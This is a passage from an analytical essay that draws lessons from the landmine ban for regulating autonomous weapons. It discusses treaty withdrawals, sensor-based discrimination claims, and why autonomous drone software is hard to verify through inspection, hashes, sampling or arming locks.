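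The strict rule suited most of its members and led some of them to destroy weapons they would otherwise have kept, so the later departures do not mean it was unrealistic from the start. They do show that it depended on a level of threat that later changed, and that members had little way of making a frightened government stay. A milder rule might have kept all five departing states, because it would have let them store self-destructing mines, but it would also have let states keep many of the 55 million mines they destroyed.

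The countries that have left the treaty have not yet shown how much the ban still influences them. Finland says it is still committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. If Finland stores its new mines and never lays them in peacetime, civilians will lose less protection than the number of departures suggests, but the loss will be much larger if it sells them abroad or other members also leave.

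### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Supporters won the landmine ban when they had a consensus text that fell short, a large group of willing states and one government prepared to host negotiations elsewhere. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons now have the first two, and they still have ways to take negotiations outside the consensus forum.

The ban also avoided arguments about how good a mine's sensor is. In 2015 engineers working on Russia's POM-3 mine claimed that it could tell soldiers from civilians by the vibration of their footsteps. Under the Mine Ban Convention the claim makes no difference, because the mine still goes off when a person comes near. A rule that allowed sufficiently discriminating mines would require someone to test the sensor, and Russia would be unlikely to provide one. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the same advantage,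 because it does not depend on the quality of the software.

The comparison with landmines is weaker on military value. Before 2025, several armies considered the mines dispensable and said so publicly. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful, and Ukraine and Russia are both building industries around them. A government that agreed to a comparable ban today would be giving up future capabilities rather than old stockpiles.

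### Verifying software

The mine ban has no standing body of inspectors. Members report on themselves, and the Monitor's researchers check those reports against news, photographs, interviews and social media. This works reasonably well because a mine is a physical object. A specialist can identify a PMN-2, a common Soviet-designed mine, from a photograph and say what sets it off.

Monitors often cannot determine who laid a mine. Thailand accused Cambodian troops of planting the PMN-2 mines that injured Thai soldiers in July and August 2025, and Cambodia denied it. The following year's Monitor attributed mine use along that border only to unconfirmed actors. In countries along the Sahara's southern edge, ICBL-CMC found it difficult even to confirm that victims had set off the homemade bombs that killed them.

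Among landmines, the Claymore is the closest parallel to the problem with autonomous drones. The ban allows it when a soldier fires it but not when a tripwire does, and an inspector who finds one in position can look for the wire. A drone that attacks only trucks marked by its pilot may have the same camera, computer and warhead as one that searches for trucks itself, and differ only in a setting. An inspector would then be unable to tell them apart by examining the hardware.

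Inspectors could look for an antenna, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia. But finding one would not be conclusive, because a drone with an antenna can also search by itself once its crew allows it to.

Inspectors could instead check the program. An army would deposit an approved version, and inspectors would calculate a "hash" from it, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. They could then compare it with a hash calculated from the memory of a drone in a depot, without reading the secret software itself. This method has three problems. The drone's computer might supply the approved copy for inspection but run a different one. A matching hash shows that the program is the approved one, but not what it will attack, which even its makers may be unable to predict if it learned from examples. And if the approved program contains both a lock-on mode and a search mode, the hash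 will match whichever mode the crew selects in battle.

Checking a sample would take little effort. If one drone in twenty in a large fleet carried forbidden software, a random check of 59 drones would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. But deleted software is easy to reinstall, so the result would hold only for the day of the check, as with an armed group's pledge. Finland, by contrast, needs money, factories and time to replace the million mines it destroyed, and its neighbours can watch it do so.

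A physical lock would be harder to reverse. Engineers could build a fuse that arms only after receiving a coded signal from an operator, and inspectors could examine the circuit. But a signal sent at launch would prove only that someone had launched the drone. Requiring the signal just before impact would give stronger evidence of human control, but forces would have to keep a radio link to the drone until then, a requirement Ukraine would probably refuse.

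A treaty that banned possession of anything capable of autonomous attack would therefore be nearly impossible to verify, and it would cover a large share of modern drones. Violations of a ban on using such weapons against people would leave more evidence, such as wounded survivors, video and sometimes wreckage whose software lists "person" as a target. Investigators would still have to show that no pilot had chosen the victim, which they don't have to do with mines.
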